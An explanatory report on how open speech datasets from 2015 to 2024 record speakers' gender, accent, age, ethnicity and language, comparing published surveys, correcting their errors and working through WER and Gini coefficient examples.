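# Demographic and accent coverage in open speech datasets, 2015 to 2024

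## What is an open speech dataset, and what can it record about its speakers?

An open speech dataset is a public collection of voice recordings, each usually paired with a transcript. Engineers use these datasets to build and test speech recognition (ASR) software, which turns speech into text, and speech synthesis (TTS) software, which turns text into speech. LibriSpeech, released in 2015, holds about 1,000 hours of English audiobooks. Common Voice consists of recordings of volunteers reading short scripts. Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2026) puts its size at 33,150 hours in 133 languages.

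A speech recogniser works best on speech that resembles its training data, so one trained only on adult speakers of a standard dialect can perform poorly on children's speech or on regional and ethnic dialects. Anyone who wants to predict or measure this problem needs to know whose voices a dataset contains.

Under Open Knowledge's *The Open Definition*, data is open if anyone can use, modify and share it for any purpose, subject at most to conditions that preserve its provenance and openness. The Open Data Handbook splits this into a legal requirement (a licence that permits reuse) and a technical one (machine-readable files, available in bulk, at no more than the cost of copying). Speech researchers often use the word more loosely. In *Gender Representation in Open Source Speech Resources*, Garnerin, Rossato and Besacier (2020) observed that most speech resources cost money, and they limited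 their survey to OpenSLR, a site where everything is free to download. OpenSLR lists LibriSpeech, TED talks and synthesis data for four South African languages. A free download can still fall short of the formal definition, for example if its licence forbids commercial use.

### How recordings train and test a recogniser

During training, the recogniser receives a recording and predicts its transcript one letter, or one short chunk of letters, at a time. Each prediction receives a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the recogniser gave to the correct letter or chunk, so the penalty is close to zero when that probability is high and grows as it falls. The training program adds up the penalties over the sentence and adjusts the recogniser to reduce the total, then repeats this across the whole collection. Some newer systems first learn general patterns of speech from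 recordings without transcripts, but they still need a smaller transcribed set to learn to write words.

OpenAI trained its Whisper speech recogniser on 680,000 hours of audio, most of it in English, and has not released the data. OWSM, an open counterpart, uses about 180,000 hours of public recordings, mainly transcribed by hand, from datasets including LibriSpeech and Common Voice.

For testing, engineers hold back some recordings, run the finished system on them and compare its output with the human transcripts. The usual score is the word error rate (WER):

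WER = 100 × (substitutions + deletions + insertions) ÷ number of words actually spoken

Suppose a person says "please call my sister after lunch" and the software returns "please call sister after a launch". The software has deleted "my", inserted "a" and substituted "launch" for "lunch". Three errors in six spoken words give a word error rate (WER) of 50%. Because insertions count, the rate can exceed 100%. If the software returns ten wrong words for four spoken ones, the WER is 250%. All words count equally, so missing "Tuesday" raises the rate as much as missing "of". Evaluators usually standardize both texts first, for instance by unifying British and American spellings, so that "colour" does not count as an error.

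### Why synthesis data often has few voices

Speech synthesis has traditionally needed a different kind of dataset. A recogniser needs recordings of many speakers because it has to work for people who are not in its training data, while a conventional synthesiser learns one consistent voice from many hours of a single person's clear speech. In a chapter of the same textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) write that engineers used to record hundreds of hours of one talker in a laboratory, and recorded another talker if they wanted a second voice.

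LJ Speech, a popular public dataset, has 24 hours of one woman reading audiobooks. *CSS10* (2019), a set of single-speaker datasets in ten languages, draws on the volunteer audiobook site LibriVox. It leaves out languages with under four hours of solo recordings because it was uncertain whether training would succeed with so little. *Building African Voices* (2022) puts the amount needed for training at 25 minutes or more, based on experiments with Luo and Suba, two East African languages. The true minimum could be lower, since 25 minutes was the smallest amount tested and larger amounts brought no significant improvement.

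Stanford's lecture slides *TTS Waveform Synthesis* call for recordings made with a good microphone and very little background noise, including page turning and breathing. They also warn that a system trained on a single speaker will clone that speaker's accent. The choice of reader for a one-voice dataset therefore determines the accent of the synthesised speech.

Microsoft trained VALL-E, a newer kind of speech synthesiser, on 60,000 hours of English from more than 7,000 speakers. It can imitate a new voice from a three-second sample. The make-up of a large group of speakers matters for such synthesisers, much as it does for speech recognition.

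### Read or spontaneous, elicited or found

Read speech comes from people reading a text aloud, and spontaneous speech from people talking freely, even if somebody else picked the topic. *Augmented Datasheets for Speech Datasets and Ethical Decision-Making* (Papakyriakopoulos, Bourke and colleagues, 2023) reports that people reading aloud tend to sound tenser and more formal and to control their articulation. That makes their speech easier to recognise. Jurafsky and Martin list error rates from around 2023 and 2024 of 1.4% on the easier part of LibriSpeech, 5.8% on telephone conversations between strangers and 25.5% on dinner parties. Speaking style explains only part of the difference, since the dinner-party microphones were also some distance from the guests.

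Speech in a dataset is either elicited, meaning that someone recorded it for the dataset, or found, meaning that it already existed, for example as audiobooks, broadcasts or online video. Both kinds can be read or spontaneous. Common Voice is elicited and read, while *SPIRE-SIES* (2023), in which speakers of Indian English describe pictures, is elicited and spontaneous. Audiobooks are found and read.

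Parliamentary recordings are found speech that can range from read or rehearsed to spontaneous, as in the Danish debates in *FT Speech* (2020). For *The Norwegian Parliamentary Speech Corpus* (2022), the compilers asked the parliament's stenographers to point out meetings with plenty of unplanned talk. Dataset makers use parliamentary recordings because official transcripts exist and the recordings are often in the public domain. *The ParlaSpeech Collection of Automatically Generated Speech and Text Datasets* (2024) notes that Croatian had no open dataset of paired speech and text before its makers turned to this source. The drawback is that all the speakers are politicians.

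### Accent, dialect and variety

An accent is a way of pronouncing a language, shaped by region, first language or social group. In French-accented Spanish, for example, some of the sounds and rhythms of French carry over. A dialect also differs in grammar and vocabulary. In African American Vernacular English, "she be working" describes a habit, where a speaker of standard English would say "she usually works". Variety is the neutral word for any form of a language, including accents, dialects and the way adults talk to small children. The categories overlap. Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues count Texan English as all three.

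Read speech records accent better than dialect. When a Texan volunteer reads a sentence from Wikipedia aloud, the recording preserves their accent, but the script determines the words and grammar. To capture a dialect in full, a dataset needs speakers who choose their own words, or at least a script in that dialect.

### Present, labelled, or only counted

Discussions of who is "in" a dataset often mix up three questions. How much of a group's speech, if any, does the dataset contain? Did anyone record which speakers belong to the group? Can users match that information to individual recordings, or does a paper give only a total?

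A speech dataset covers a group of speakers if it contains any of their speech. Speaker labels are recorded facts about a speaker that are linked to that speaker's recordings. A dataset can have coverage without labels. For example, if a collection of English audiobooks includes some Welsh readers but nobody recorded where the readers come from, the Welsh speech will help train a recogniser, but users cannot find it or measure errors on it. If the accompanying paper states that 60 of the 400 readers are Welsh but the files do not show which 60, users know the coverage by head count but still cannot calculate an error rate for Welsh readers. Sclite, the standard free scoring program, can report word error rate (WER) for each speaker only if the sentences carry speaker identifiers, and results by accent also require a list that links each identifier to an accent.

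LibriSpeech has no accent labels, but its division into "clean" and "other" portions partly tracks accent. Its makers ran a recogniser over all the audio, computed a word error rate (WER) for each speaker, and put roughly the half with lower error rates in "clean" and the rest in "other". Jurafsky and Martin point out that accents in the clean portion are closer to US English. The recordings there are also of higher quality, so a speaker could be in "other" because of a poor microphone just as easily as because of a Scottish accent.

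Garnerin and colleagues checked 66 corpora for information about speakers' gender. They noted whether it came from a metadata file (a table of facts about the speakers), the way the data was organised, or a paper, which was the only source for five corpora. When they found nothing and the corpus was small enough, they sometimes listened to the recordings and judged gender themselves. A label guessed by a listener or a classifier in this way is called an inferred label. They acknowledged that their guesses relied on stereotypes of how men and women sound, often in languages they did not know. Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues favour self-reported labels, which come from the speaker, partly because wrong labels undermine any later test of whether a system treats groups equally.

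### Counting speakers or counting hours

Even when every speaker is labelled, a dataset can be balanced by number of speakers but not by hours of speech. Imagine a dataset with 50 women who recorded one hour each and 50 men who recorded three hours each. Half the speakers are women, but they supply only 50 of the 200 hours, or 25%, so a recogniser trained on the whole collection gets three times as much male speech as female. A paper that gave only the number of women and men would be accurate but would leave most readers with the wrong impression. If the dataset included a gender label for each speaker, anyone could add up the hours for each group.

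The hours of speech in a dataset measure how much material there is to learn from, but the number of speakers is a better guide to variety, because a third hour from one person adds more of the same voice.

Real collections show the same gap. Garnerin, Rossato and Besacier (2019), in *Gender Representation in French Broadcast Corpora and Its Impact on ASR Performance*, examined about 100 hours of French radio and television that they used to train a speech recogniser. Women were 33.2% of the speakers but had 22.6% of the speech time. Ninety-five prominent speakers, under 4% of the total, had 35.7% of the speech time. Among them, the men averaged 25.2 minutes each and the women 15.9.

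Many datasets count utterances instead, which are harder to interpret. An utterance is roughly one stretch of speech, but Garnerin and colleagues found that dataset makers did not define the term clearly and that utterance counts had no consistent relation to duration. In *SPIRE-SIES*, Marathi speakers have the most samples, but Telugu speakers have the most hours. Counts can also hide very unequal contributions. Six men and six women recorded evaluation material for *NADI 2026* (2026), a shared task on Arabic dialects. The women supplied 47% of the utterances, but contributions varied more by region. The only speaker from Kebili, in Tunisia, contributed 110 utterances, while the only speaker from Sfax contributed 24.

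Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues ask dataset makers to publish the hours of speech and number of speakers for combinations of characteristics. Readers could not tell from separate totals for women and for older people that a dataset has almost no older women.

### Over-represented compared with whom?

To tell whether a group is over- or underrepresented in a dataset, we have to compare its share of the hours or speakers with its share of a reference population, the group of people the dataset is supposed to resemble. This seems simple for gender, because women are about half of most populations, but there is no similar default for accent.

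Suppose that speakers with a coastal accent supply 20% of the hours in a dataset. All the figures below are invented.

| Reference population | Coastal speakers' share of that population | Dataset share ÷ population share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents of the country | 20% | 1.0 | In proportion |
| Everyone who speaks the language, worldwide | 5% | 4.0 | Over-represented |
| Users of one voice assistant | 40% | 0.5 | Under-represented |

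The recordings are the same in every row. A public broadcaster that wants to caption programmes for the whole country would find this dataset's share of coastal accents adequate. The voice assistant company would want twice that share, because 40% of its users have coastal accents. Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues suggest that audits of commercial products may need speech that reflects the product's users. But people whom a voice assistant regularly misunderstands may stop using it, and a dataset that matched the remaining users would then leave out the speakers the product serves worst.

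Some datasets are deliberately unbalanced. A project to preserve a small language will record its speakers in numbers far beyond their share of any national population, and may have few people to choose from. Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues caution that demanding demographic parity in every dataset would most burden the researchers who do this slow and laborious work.

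## What do surveys of open speech datasets find?

*Inclusivity of AI Speech in Healthcare: A Decade Look Back* (2025) is the survey that best matches the years 2015 to 2024. It lists open datasets from that period for speech recognition and speech synthesis, the two uses its authors expected to matter most in healthcare. They searched PapersWithCode, a website that links machine-learning papers to datasets, and noted each dataset's languages, accents and speaker demographics (gender, age and ethnicity). They also looked for recordings of people with speech impairments and found none.

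Their text gives a total of 38 datasets, but the table has 41 rows, 33 for recognition and eight for synthesis. A count of the rows gives this tally:

| Information in the survey's table | Rows (of 41) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 15 | 37% |
| Accent | 9 | 22% |
| Age | 5 | 12% |
| Ethnicity | 1 | 2% |
| None of these | 23 | 56% |

Some datasets fall into several categories, so the rows add up to more than 41. Four datasets have entries for gender, accent and age: the Mandarin datasets AISHELL-2 and AISHELL-3, the multilingual translation dataset CoVoST2, and EdAcc, a 2023 collection of English accents. EdAcc is also the only one with an entry for ethnicity.

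Accent entries are more common for Mandarin than for English. Four of the nine Mandarin datasets have one, usually a division into northern, southern and other speakers. Of the 13 English-only datasets, two have one: EdAcc, with nine accents, and SPGISpeech, whose entry mentions native and non-native speakers.

The table shows no clear improvement over time. Four of the ten datasets (40%) from 2015 to 2019 have at least one of the four kinds of information, compared with 14 of the 31 (45%) from 2020 to 2024. With so few early datasets, a difference of five percentage points is too small to show a trend.

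Nine of the 15 gender entries read "Balance Male and Female", which describes the proportions of a dataset. Five read "Gender", which indicates only that some information exists, and the one for CoVoST2 mentions three genders. The tally therefore counts datasets for which the survey found any information about gender, whether or not they have the speaker labels a user would need to calculate error rates for women and men.

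### Three other surveys

Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues based their documentation advice partly on their own survey of speech datasets. They searched the catalogues PapersWithCode, OpenSLR and Hugging Face for the word "speech" and found 432 datasets, or 220 after removing duplicates and wrongly categorised entries. They then picked 100 at random and looked up 26 features of each, including the number of speakers, their genders, ages, accents and dialects, and whether the dataset was derived from another.

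Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues found that only 3% of the datasets included non-binary speakers, and fewer than 10% were balanced on gender and age. The 3% seems to refer to their random sample of 100 datasets rather than all 220, because they say elsewhere that "less than a handful" include recordings of non-binary people, and 3% of 220 would be six or seven. These are the best available figures for open speech datasets in general because the sample was drawn randomly from three catalogues.

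The researchers also filled in their own questionnaire for five popular datasets, including LibriSpeech, Common Voice and VoxPopuli, a collection of European Parliament recordings. They could not answer every question even for these datasets, and concluded that many of the answers were known only to the people who had made them.

The other two surveys looked at fewer datasets in more depth. For *Right the docs*, Reid and Williams (2023) interviewed 13 people who work with voice data and then examined the documentation of nine datasets. They had approached 32 people, but 19 declined. Ten of the 13 interviewees were men, and eight lived in the United States or Australia.

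Some interviewees order recordings to a specification from commercial suppliers. Others, whom Reid and Williams call "scavengers", cannot afford this (one mentioned prices of tens of thousands of dollars) and have to find free datasets and work out what is in them. One interviewee had used a popular dataset for some time before listening closely and noticing that all the voices were North American. The accompanying paper mentioned this, but the interviewee had missed it. Another pointed out that nobody can listen to 100,000 hours of recordings, so a developer can only sample at random and hope to catch any problems.

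Reid and Williams reviewed nine datasets using a checklist of 41 items. They found information on gender for eight datasets, on accent for two and on age for one. Common Voice had all three. The other dataset with accent information was the Free Spoken Digit Dataset, in which people say single digits. None of the nine had information on the speakers' education or language background.

Eight of the nine datasets have gender information. Five of these have a plain "yes". For TED-LIUM and a collection of African languages, the information appears only in a paper, and LJ Speech has a single speaker. Two of the nine datasets have accent labels, but this is not an estimate of the share of all speech datasets that have them, because Reid and Williams chose the nine to differ in purpose, source and licence. One of the nine, a set of telephone conversations, comes under its distributor's own user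 agreement instead of a standard open licence.

Agnew, Barnett and colleagues (2025) wanted to know which audio datasets people use, so in *Sound Check* they started from research papers instead of catalogues. They reviewed 149 papers from May 2023 to May 2024, of which 59 were about speech, 66 about music and the rest about other sounds or a mixture. These papers used 175 datasets, including 80 speech datasets. Most of the datasets (99) appeared in only one paper, while VCTK, in which speakers read sentences from a Scottish newspaper, appeared in 14.

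Agnew and colleagues examined nine datasets closely, starting from the largest and most popular in speech, music and sound. They excluded datasets that were not freely accessible and most of those that shared a source with a larger dataset. Only four of the nine are speech datasets: Common Voice, VCTK, GigaSpeech and LibriVox audiobooks. (The 2024 version of the study covered seven datasets and did not include GigaSpeech.) None of the nine had documentation on race, ethnicity or disability.

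With so little information about the speakers, Agnew and colleagues counted words in the transcripts. In every dataset except Common Voice, "man" was two to ten times as common as "woman". They also found that words about women were associated with words about families and childcare. They concluded from this analysis of what people say in the recordings that audio datasets are often biased against women. The word counts don't measure how many of the voices are female, since a novel would give the same counts whether a woman or a man read it aloud.

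All four surveys cover only datasets that outsiders can find out about. Of the 157 papers that Agnew and colleagues considered, 65 used at least one proprietary dataset. Together, the papers used 77 proprietary datasets, 61 of which the owners had not released.

### How many datasets come from LibriVox?

LibriVox volunteers record books whose copyright has expired. Agnew and colleagues found that 35 of the 59 speech papers (59%) used LibriVox or a dataset derived from it. Among the derived datasets, LibriSpeech appeared in 12 papers, LJ Speech and LibriTTS in nine each, and Libri-Light in six.

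Agnew and colleagues searched for papers with the word "generative" in the title, abstract or other catalogue details. They then kept only the most recent 304 of 1,561 results for speech, to match the number for music. The 59 papers therefore lean towards systems that produce speech, for which LJ Speech and LibriTTS are standard training data. The percentage could be higher or lower among papers on speech recognition.

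Even so, the finding means that a count of datasets can overstate the variety of speakers in them. A developer who trains a system on Libri-Light and tests it on LibriSpeech has used two datasets but only one community of volunteer readers. A good result would be little evidence that the system works for people who would never record an audiobook. Any information LibriVox lacks about its readers is also missing from the datasets derived from it, unless somebody adds it later. Agnew and colleagues found that LibriVox documents gender (as female or male) but not age, so more than half of the speech papers in their sample used recordings of readers whose ages are unknown.

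The books matter too. Many are over a century old, so the readers' accents may be contemporary but their vocabulary is not.

The same overlap affects the tally of 41. LibriTTS is a version of LibriSpeech for speech synthesis. VOiCES, listed in the table as "VOICE", is a gender-balanced subset of LibriSpeech, according to Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues. The table therefore counts some readers three times. CoVoST and CoVoST2 take their recordings from Common Voice, which has no row of its own.

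A few rows in the survey's table describe datasets that contain synthetic speech. The spoken English translations in CVSS are synthetic, as is the audio in SOMOS, a dataset for judging how natural synthetic voices sound. United-Syn-Med's name suggests that it also contains synthetic speech. An empty ethnicity entry means something different for these datasets, because nobody recorded the synthetic sentences. The relevant speakers are those whose recordings trained the synthesiser, and the table has no column for them.

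Counting rows is therefore a poor way to estimate how many different people open datasets have recorded. It is more useful for roughly estimating how often dataset makers publish information about speakers, provided the entries are correct.

### Checking the surveys against the datasets

LibriSpeech is a good test of accuracy because it is one of the best-known speech datasets and three of the surveys discuss it. Its makers designed it to be reasonably balanced by gender, and it comes with a file that gives every reader's gender. *Inclusivity of AI Speech in Healthcare* wrongly names it as an example of a dataset that does not specify the gender distribution of its speakers.

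An online copy of that file, *librispeech_speakers.txt*, lists each reader's ID number, gender (F or M), portion of the dataset, minutes of speech and name. Reader 14, for example, is female and contributes 25.03 minutes to one of the training portions. These details are enough to calculate women's share of the speech and a separate error rate for each gender. Reid and Williams correctly mark LibriSpeech as having gender information.

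The decade survey's own table shows the mistake. It lists "No" for LibriSpeech, but "Gender" for VOiCES and "Balance Male and Female" for LibriTTS, although both datasets consist of speech by LibriSpeech readers.

Surveys disagree about whether Common Voice documents speakers' accents. Agnew and colleagues mark it as having no accent documentation, while Reid and Williams mark it as having some. Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues support the latter, having found a free-text field in which speakers describe their own accent. The "no" is probably an error or the result of a narrow definition. Agnew and colleagues may have counted regional information under "locale/country", which they do mark as present. They also looked at a later version of the dataset (17, where Reid and Williams used 13), but the accent information is unlikely to have disappeared in between.

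VoxPopuli has a similar problem. The decade survey lists "No" for accent, but Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues report that VoxPopuli's makers classified accents by the speakers' country of origin. This method is crude, because two people from the same country can sound very different, but it still provides accent information that a user could use to calculate separate error rates.

Mistakes about where a dataset comes from are harder to spot. Reid and Williams describe LJ Speech as a subset of LibriSpeech, whereas Agnew and colleagues list it as coming directly from LibriVox. The amount of speech per reader supports LibriVox. LibriSpeech has 982 hours of speech from 2,484 readers, an average of about 24 minutes each, and its makers tried to keep the amounts similar. LJ Speech has 24 hours from one woman, about 60 times that average, so it cannot be a subset of LibriSpeech.

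The surveys also contain small counting errors. Besides reporting 38 datasets when there are 41, the decade survey lists 16 languages for CoVoST2 in its table and 21 in its text. The 2024 version of *Sound Check* refers to 13 datasets from LibriVox but lists 11. These errors don't change the main conclusions, but they are a reason to count the rows before quoting a total.

### Why the surveys make mistakes

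The choice of catalogue is part of the explanation. The decade survey relied on PapersWithCode alone, so it could cover only what a search of that catalogue found. Its table leaves out Common Voice, one of the few large datasets in which speakers can give their own age, gender and accent. It also leaves out African-language datasets, although OpenSLR has some. The paper acknowledges that its search may have excluded less well-known datasets, but the absence of Common Voice shows that it could also miss famous ones.

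A search based on popularity shows what most researchers use, but it will make the field look less varied than it is. Agnew and colleagues mention two projects that set out to make speech data more diverse, the Corpus of Regional African American Language and the Mid-Atlantic Gender Expansive Speech Corpus. Specialised collections like these are unlikely to be among the five largest or five most-used speech datasets in a given year.

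Errors also depend on which documents people read. OpenSLR's description of LibriSpeech gives the number of hours, the audio quality and the origin in LibriVox but doesn't mention gender, so somebody who checked only that page would reasonably write "no". They would have to open the speaker file or read further to find the gender labels. This is only a plausible account of the LibriSpeech mistake, because the decade survey does not explain how its authors arrived at each entry. Reid and Williams looked at websites, code repositories, papers and the files inside the datasets, which helps explain why they found gender information for eight of nine datasets.

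Yes-or-no coding can be ambiguous even when the coders have read everything about a dataset. Among the datasets that Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues compared, "accent: yes" would refer to a description in the speaker's own words in Common Voice and to a country of origin in VoxPopuli. In LibriSpeech, it could even refer to the split between "clean" and "other" recordings, which partly tracks accent. Reid and Williams give LibriSpeech a "no" for accent, which is more useful to anyone who needs to find its Scottish readers.

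A "yes" also doesn't show how much of a dataset the information covers. If a form asks for accent in a free-text field, some speakers will write "Glasgow", some will write "slight lisp" and others will leave it blank. The dataset gets the same "yes" whether 5% or 95% of its recordings have a usable answer, so a developer who downloads it to test a system on Glaswegian speech may find only a handful of clips.

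Reid and Williams partly avoided this problem by allowing answers such as "implied" and "not in dataset, but distribution specified in paper". Their summary of the result as eight datasets out of nine omits these details. They left the question of how the datasets represented accent to separate work.

A survey would be more reliable if it recorded where each kind of information is found, who supplied it, and what share of the hours it covers. It would then list LibriSpeech's gender labels as a field in the speaker file that covers every reader, and TED-LIUM's gender figures as a statement in a paper. This would take much longer than filling in "yes" or "no" for 41 datasets, but it would separate datasets that developers can use for testing from those that come with only an overall total.

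### Which findings hold across the surveys

The table below compares the three surveys that allow a direct count. For Agnew and colleagues, it includes only the four datasets that consist of speech.

| Datasets with information on | *Inclusivity of AI Speech in Healthcare* (41 rows) | Reid and Williams (9 datasets) | Agnew and colleagues (4 datasets) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 15 | 8 | 3 |
| Accent | 9 | 2 | 2 |
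| Age | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Ethnicity | 1 | Not on the checklist | 0 |

Gender has the highest count in every column. Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues also write that many datasets have gender labels. The corrections above make little difference. If we count LibriSpeech's gender labels and VoxPopuli's accent classes, the first column rises to 16 for gender and 10 for accent, and the number of rows without any information falls from 23 to 21. If we count Common Voice's accent field, accent ties with gender in the last column, but with only four datasets, a single change has a large effect.

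Ethnicity is almost entirely absent from the surveyed datasets. Only EdAcc includes it in the decade survey, and Agnew and colleagues found it in none of their nine datasets. This result is less sensitive to mistakes than the others, since several entries would have to be wrong for ethnicity to be even moderately common.

Few open speech datasets identify any speakers as non-binary. Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues found non-binary speakers in 3% of datasets, and CoVoST2 is the only dataset in the decade survey listed with more than two genders. Agnew and colleagues describe the gender information in VCTK and LibriVox as binary. People outside the two categories may well have contributed recordings to these datasets, but binary labels can't identify them.

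The surveys also agree about some individual datasets. Both the decade survey and Agnew and colleagues found no information on accent, age, gender or ethnicity in GigaSpeech, which combines audiobooks, podcasts and YouTube videos. Because they checked separately, it is less likely that the information exists and was overlooked.

The percentages are much less dependable than the order. Gender information is available for 37% of datasets in the decade survey and 89% in Reid and Williams. The gap reflects differences in how datasets were chosen, which documents were read and what counted as gender information. Neither figure, nor their average, is a reliable estimate for open speech data as a whole. For a particular dataset, the speaker file is better evidence than any of the surveys.

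## Which languages are recorded, and how many hours does each have?

Dataset makers nearly always name the language of their recordings, even when they publish nothing else about the speakers, so researchers can compare languages across many more datasets than accents or ages. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues published an audit of public text, speech and video datasets that included 95 speech datasets, with about 775,000 hours of recordings in 260 languages.

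One study examined the languages in text, speech and video datasets and the countries of the organisations that created them. Organisations in North America and Europe created 93% of the text and more than 60% of the hours of speech and video. Those in Africa and South America created less than 0.2% of the material. The amount of data from under-represented creators and languages grew every year, but other data grew too, and their relative position did not improve significantly. For speech, the Gini coefficient across creators' countries was 0.86, with no significant improvement since 2013.

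A Gini coefficient ranges from 0, when every country has created the same amount of speech data, to nearly 1, when one country has created all of it. The value would be 0.86 if 14% of countries had each created the same amount and the rest had created none. The actual distribution is about as unequal, though it doesn't follow this exact split.

### Why more languages need not mean less concentration

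The Gini coefficient works for languages as well as countries. Take every pair of languages (in both orders, and including each language paired with itself), work out the difference in hours, and average the differences. Then divide by twice the average number of hours per language:

Gini = average difference between two languages ÷ (2 × average hours per language)

Suppose a collection has 70 hours of one language and 10 hours of each of three others. Pairing every language with every language, including itself, and counting both orders gives 16 pairs. Six of them combine the large language with a small one and differ by 60 hours, while the other ten have no difference, so the average difference is 360 ÷ 16 = 22.5 hours. The average language has 25 hours, and dividing the average difference by twice that gives a Gini coefficient of 22.5 ÷ 50 = 0.45.

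If the collection then gains another language with 70 hours and three more with 10 hours each, 24 of the 64 pairs differ by 60 hours, so the average difference is still 22.5 hours and the Gini coefficient is still 0.45. The makers could truthfully announce that they had doubled both the number of languages and the total hours, but each small language would still have 60 fewer hours than a large one.

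New languages can even push the coefficient up:

| Hours in each language (invented) | Languages counted | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 70, 10, 10, 10 | 4 | 0.45 |
| 70, 70, 10, 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 8 | 0.45 |
| 70, 10, 10, 10, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 8 | 0.68 |
| 70, 10, 10, 10, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 8 | 0.73 |

If the original collection gains four languages with one hour each, its Gini coefficient rises from 0.45 to 0.68, even though no other language loses hours. It rises because the 0.45 figure leaves out the four languages, which had no recordings then. If they had been counted as having zero hours from the start, the coefficient would have fallen from 0.73 to 0.68. A Gini coefficient for languages is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it includes languages that have no data.

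### Creators' countries and speakers' languages

The 0.86 describes who makes speech datasets, but it doesn't measure whose speech is in them, because organisations often collect languages from other parts of the world. Researchers at universities in the United States and Japan made YODAS, a huge collection of YouTube audio (Li, Takamichi and colleagues, 2024), so a count by creator would give all of its hours to those two countries. Yet its top three languages by duration are English, Spanish and Russian. Similarly, Mozilla, which runs Common Voice, is American, but volunteers in Rwanda and Catalonia have supplied thousands of hours.

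Both counts are useful. Dataset creators choose the languages, the licence and the questions speakers answer about themselves, so it matters if nearly all of them work on two or three continents. Someone who wants to build a Wolof speech recogniser mainly needs to know how many hours of recorded Wolof there are.

The totals also depend heavily on which datasets an audit includes. VoxPopuli and YODAS together have about 966,000 hours, more than the 775,000 in the whole audit, so its 95 speech datasets cannot include both in full. They cannot include all of CMU Wilderness either, because that collection of religious recordings covers 700 languages and the audit found only 260. VoxPopuli alone would make up half of the audited hours, so including or omitting a single dataset could move a continent's share by tens of percentage points.

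### Hours and transcripts in five multilingual datasets

Multilingual LibriSpeech (MLS) contains audiobooks, and FLEURS contains read sentences. VoxPopuli has speech from the European Parliament, and YODAS has audio from videos uploaded under a Creative Commons licence. The table combines figures from Li and colleagues, *YODAS v3* (Chen, Takamichi and colleagues, 2026) and, for Common Voice, Mozilla Foundation's *Common Voice 20 is now available*.

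| Dataset | Languages | Hours | Hours with transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Voice 20 (December 2024) | 133 | 33,150 | All have a script; volunteers had checked 22,108 |
| MLS | 8 | 50,500 | All |
| VoxPopuli | 23 | 400,000 | About 1,800 |
| FLEURS | 102 | 1,400 | All |
| YODAS | 140 | 566,419 | 86,400 with uploaded subtitles; 335,845 with automatic ones |

Apart from YODAS, the datasets with the fewest languages have the most hours. All the languages in MLS and VoxPopuli are European, and English makes up more than half of MLS. FLEURS averages 14 hours per language, which is enough to test a recogniser but not much to train one on.

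About 398,000 hours of VoxPopuli have no transcripts, so its total size is misleading for anyone who needs transcribed speech. Developers can use these hours for the early stage of training, which needs no transcripts, but not to calculate a word error rate (WER).

YODAS has 86,400 hours of speech with subtitles supplied by the uploader, 335,845 hours with subtitles produced by YouTube's speech recogniser, and 144,174 hours with no subtitles. Li and colleagues give the subtitled total as 480,000 hours, but their figures for the two parts add up to about 422,000. The list of 140 languages applies only to the uploaded subtitles. The automatic ones cover 14 languages according to the paper's text, or 20 according to one of its tables.

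About a quarter of YODAS cannot be assigned to any language, including most of the hours without subtitles. Li and colleagues identified a video's language from its subtitles, and left the video unlabelled when its subtitles pointed to different languages. They also tried software that guesses the language from the audio, with little success.

Automatic subtitles were also much less useful for training. Li and colleagues trained one English recogniser on 100,000 utterances with uploaded subtitles and another on 100,000 with automatic subtitles, after discarding badly matched utterances from both. The character error rate, which works like WER but counts letters instead of words, was 14.9% with uploaded subtitles and 32.3% with automatic ones. Most of the difference came from missing letters, so the second recogniser was leaving out a lot of speech.

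Human transcripts can be unreliable too. *Data Quality Issues in Multilingual Speech Datasets* (2025), an audit of Common Voice 17, FLEURS and VoxPopuli, found problems in some languages serious enough to create "an illusion of success" in test results. The larger-scale problems were more common in languages with less institutional support. Taiwanese Southern Min, for instance, needs decisions about spelling and dialect boundaries, according to the audit. A thousand hours of speech in such a language may therefore be less useful than the same amount of German.

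### How Common Voice grew

Common Voice has published new versions since 2019, so its growth is easy to follow. The earliest figures below come from VentureBeat's *Mozilla Common Voice updates will help train the Hey Firefox wakeword*. The version 14 figures come from Mozilla Common Voice, and the 2025 figures come from its *Release live* (2025).

| Release | Languages | Hours | Average hours per language |
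|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | 18 | 1,400 | 78 |
| Mid-2020 | 54 | 7,226 | 134 |
| Version 14 (mid-2023) | 112 | 28,117 | 251 |
| Version 20 (December 2024) | 133 | 33,150 | 249 |
| Version 23 (September 2025) | 286 | 35,921 | 126 |
| Version 24 (December 2025) | 289 | 38,932 | 135 |

Until 2023, the number of recorded hours grew faster than the number of languages. Between December 2024 and September 2025, the number of languages more than doubled, while the hours rose by 8%. Even if every new recording was in one of the 153 added languages, those languages would average at most 18 hours each.

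These figures set a minimum for the Gini coefficient of hours across languages, which is never lower than the gap between a group's share of the languages and its share of the hours. The 153 newly added languages were 53% of the languages in version 23 and had at most 8% of the hours, so the coefficient was at least 0.46. The true value must be a good deal higher, because hours are very unevenly divided among the older languages.

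Mozilla Data Collective's *Common Voice Scripted Speech 25.0* (2026) lists 3,891 hours of Catalan and 3,766 hours of English. English makes up less than a tenth of the total, although Chen and colleagues cite Common Voice as one of the datasets in which English is often more than half. Mozilla's *Common Voice dataset tops 20,000 hours* attributes major growth in Catalan to Project AINA, in which the Catalan government and the Barcelona Supercomputing Center mobilised people to record themselves.

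Recorded Pashto grew even faster, from 1.49 hours in mid-2023 to 2,768.7 hours in version 24 (Jahani, Dawodi and Baktash, 2026). Pashto already had more than 60 million speakers in 2023, so the number of speakers alone does not explain the growth.

The number of speakers is also a poor predictor of the hours recorded in other languages. Marathi, one of the largest languages of India, has 27.7 hours from 105 people, according to Mozilla Data Collective. Meadow Mari, a language of Russia's Volga region with a tiny fraction as many speakers, has 301 hours. A determined local campaign seems to matter more than the number of speakers.

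The order changes again if only validated recordings count, meaning those that other volunteers have compared with the script:

| Language | Hours recorded | Hours validated | Share validated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catalan (version 25) | 3,891 | 3,360 | 86% |
| English (version 25) | 3,766 | 2,752 | 73% |
| Pashto (version 24) | 2,769 | 976 | 35% |
| Spanish (version 25) | 2,275 | 593 | 26% |
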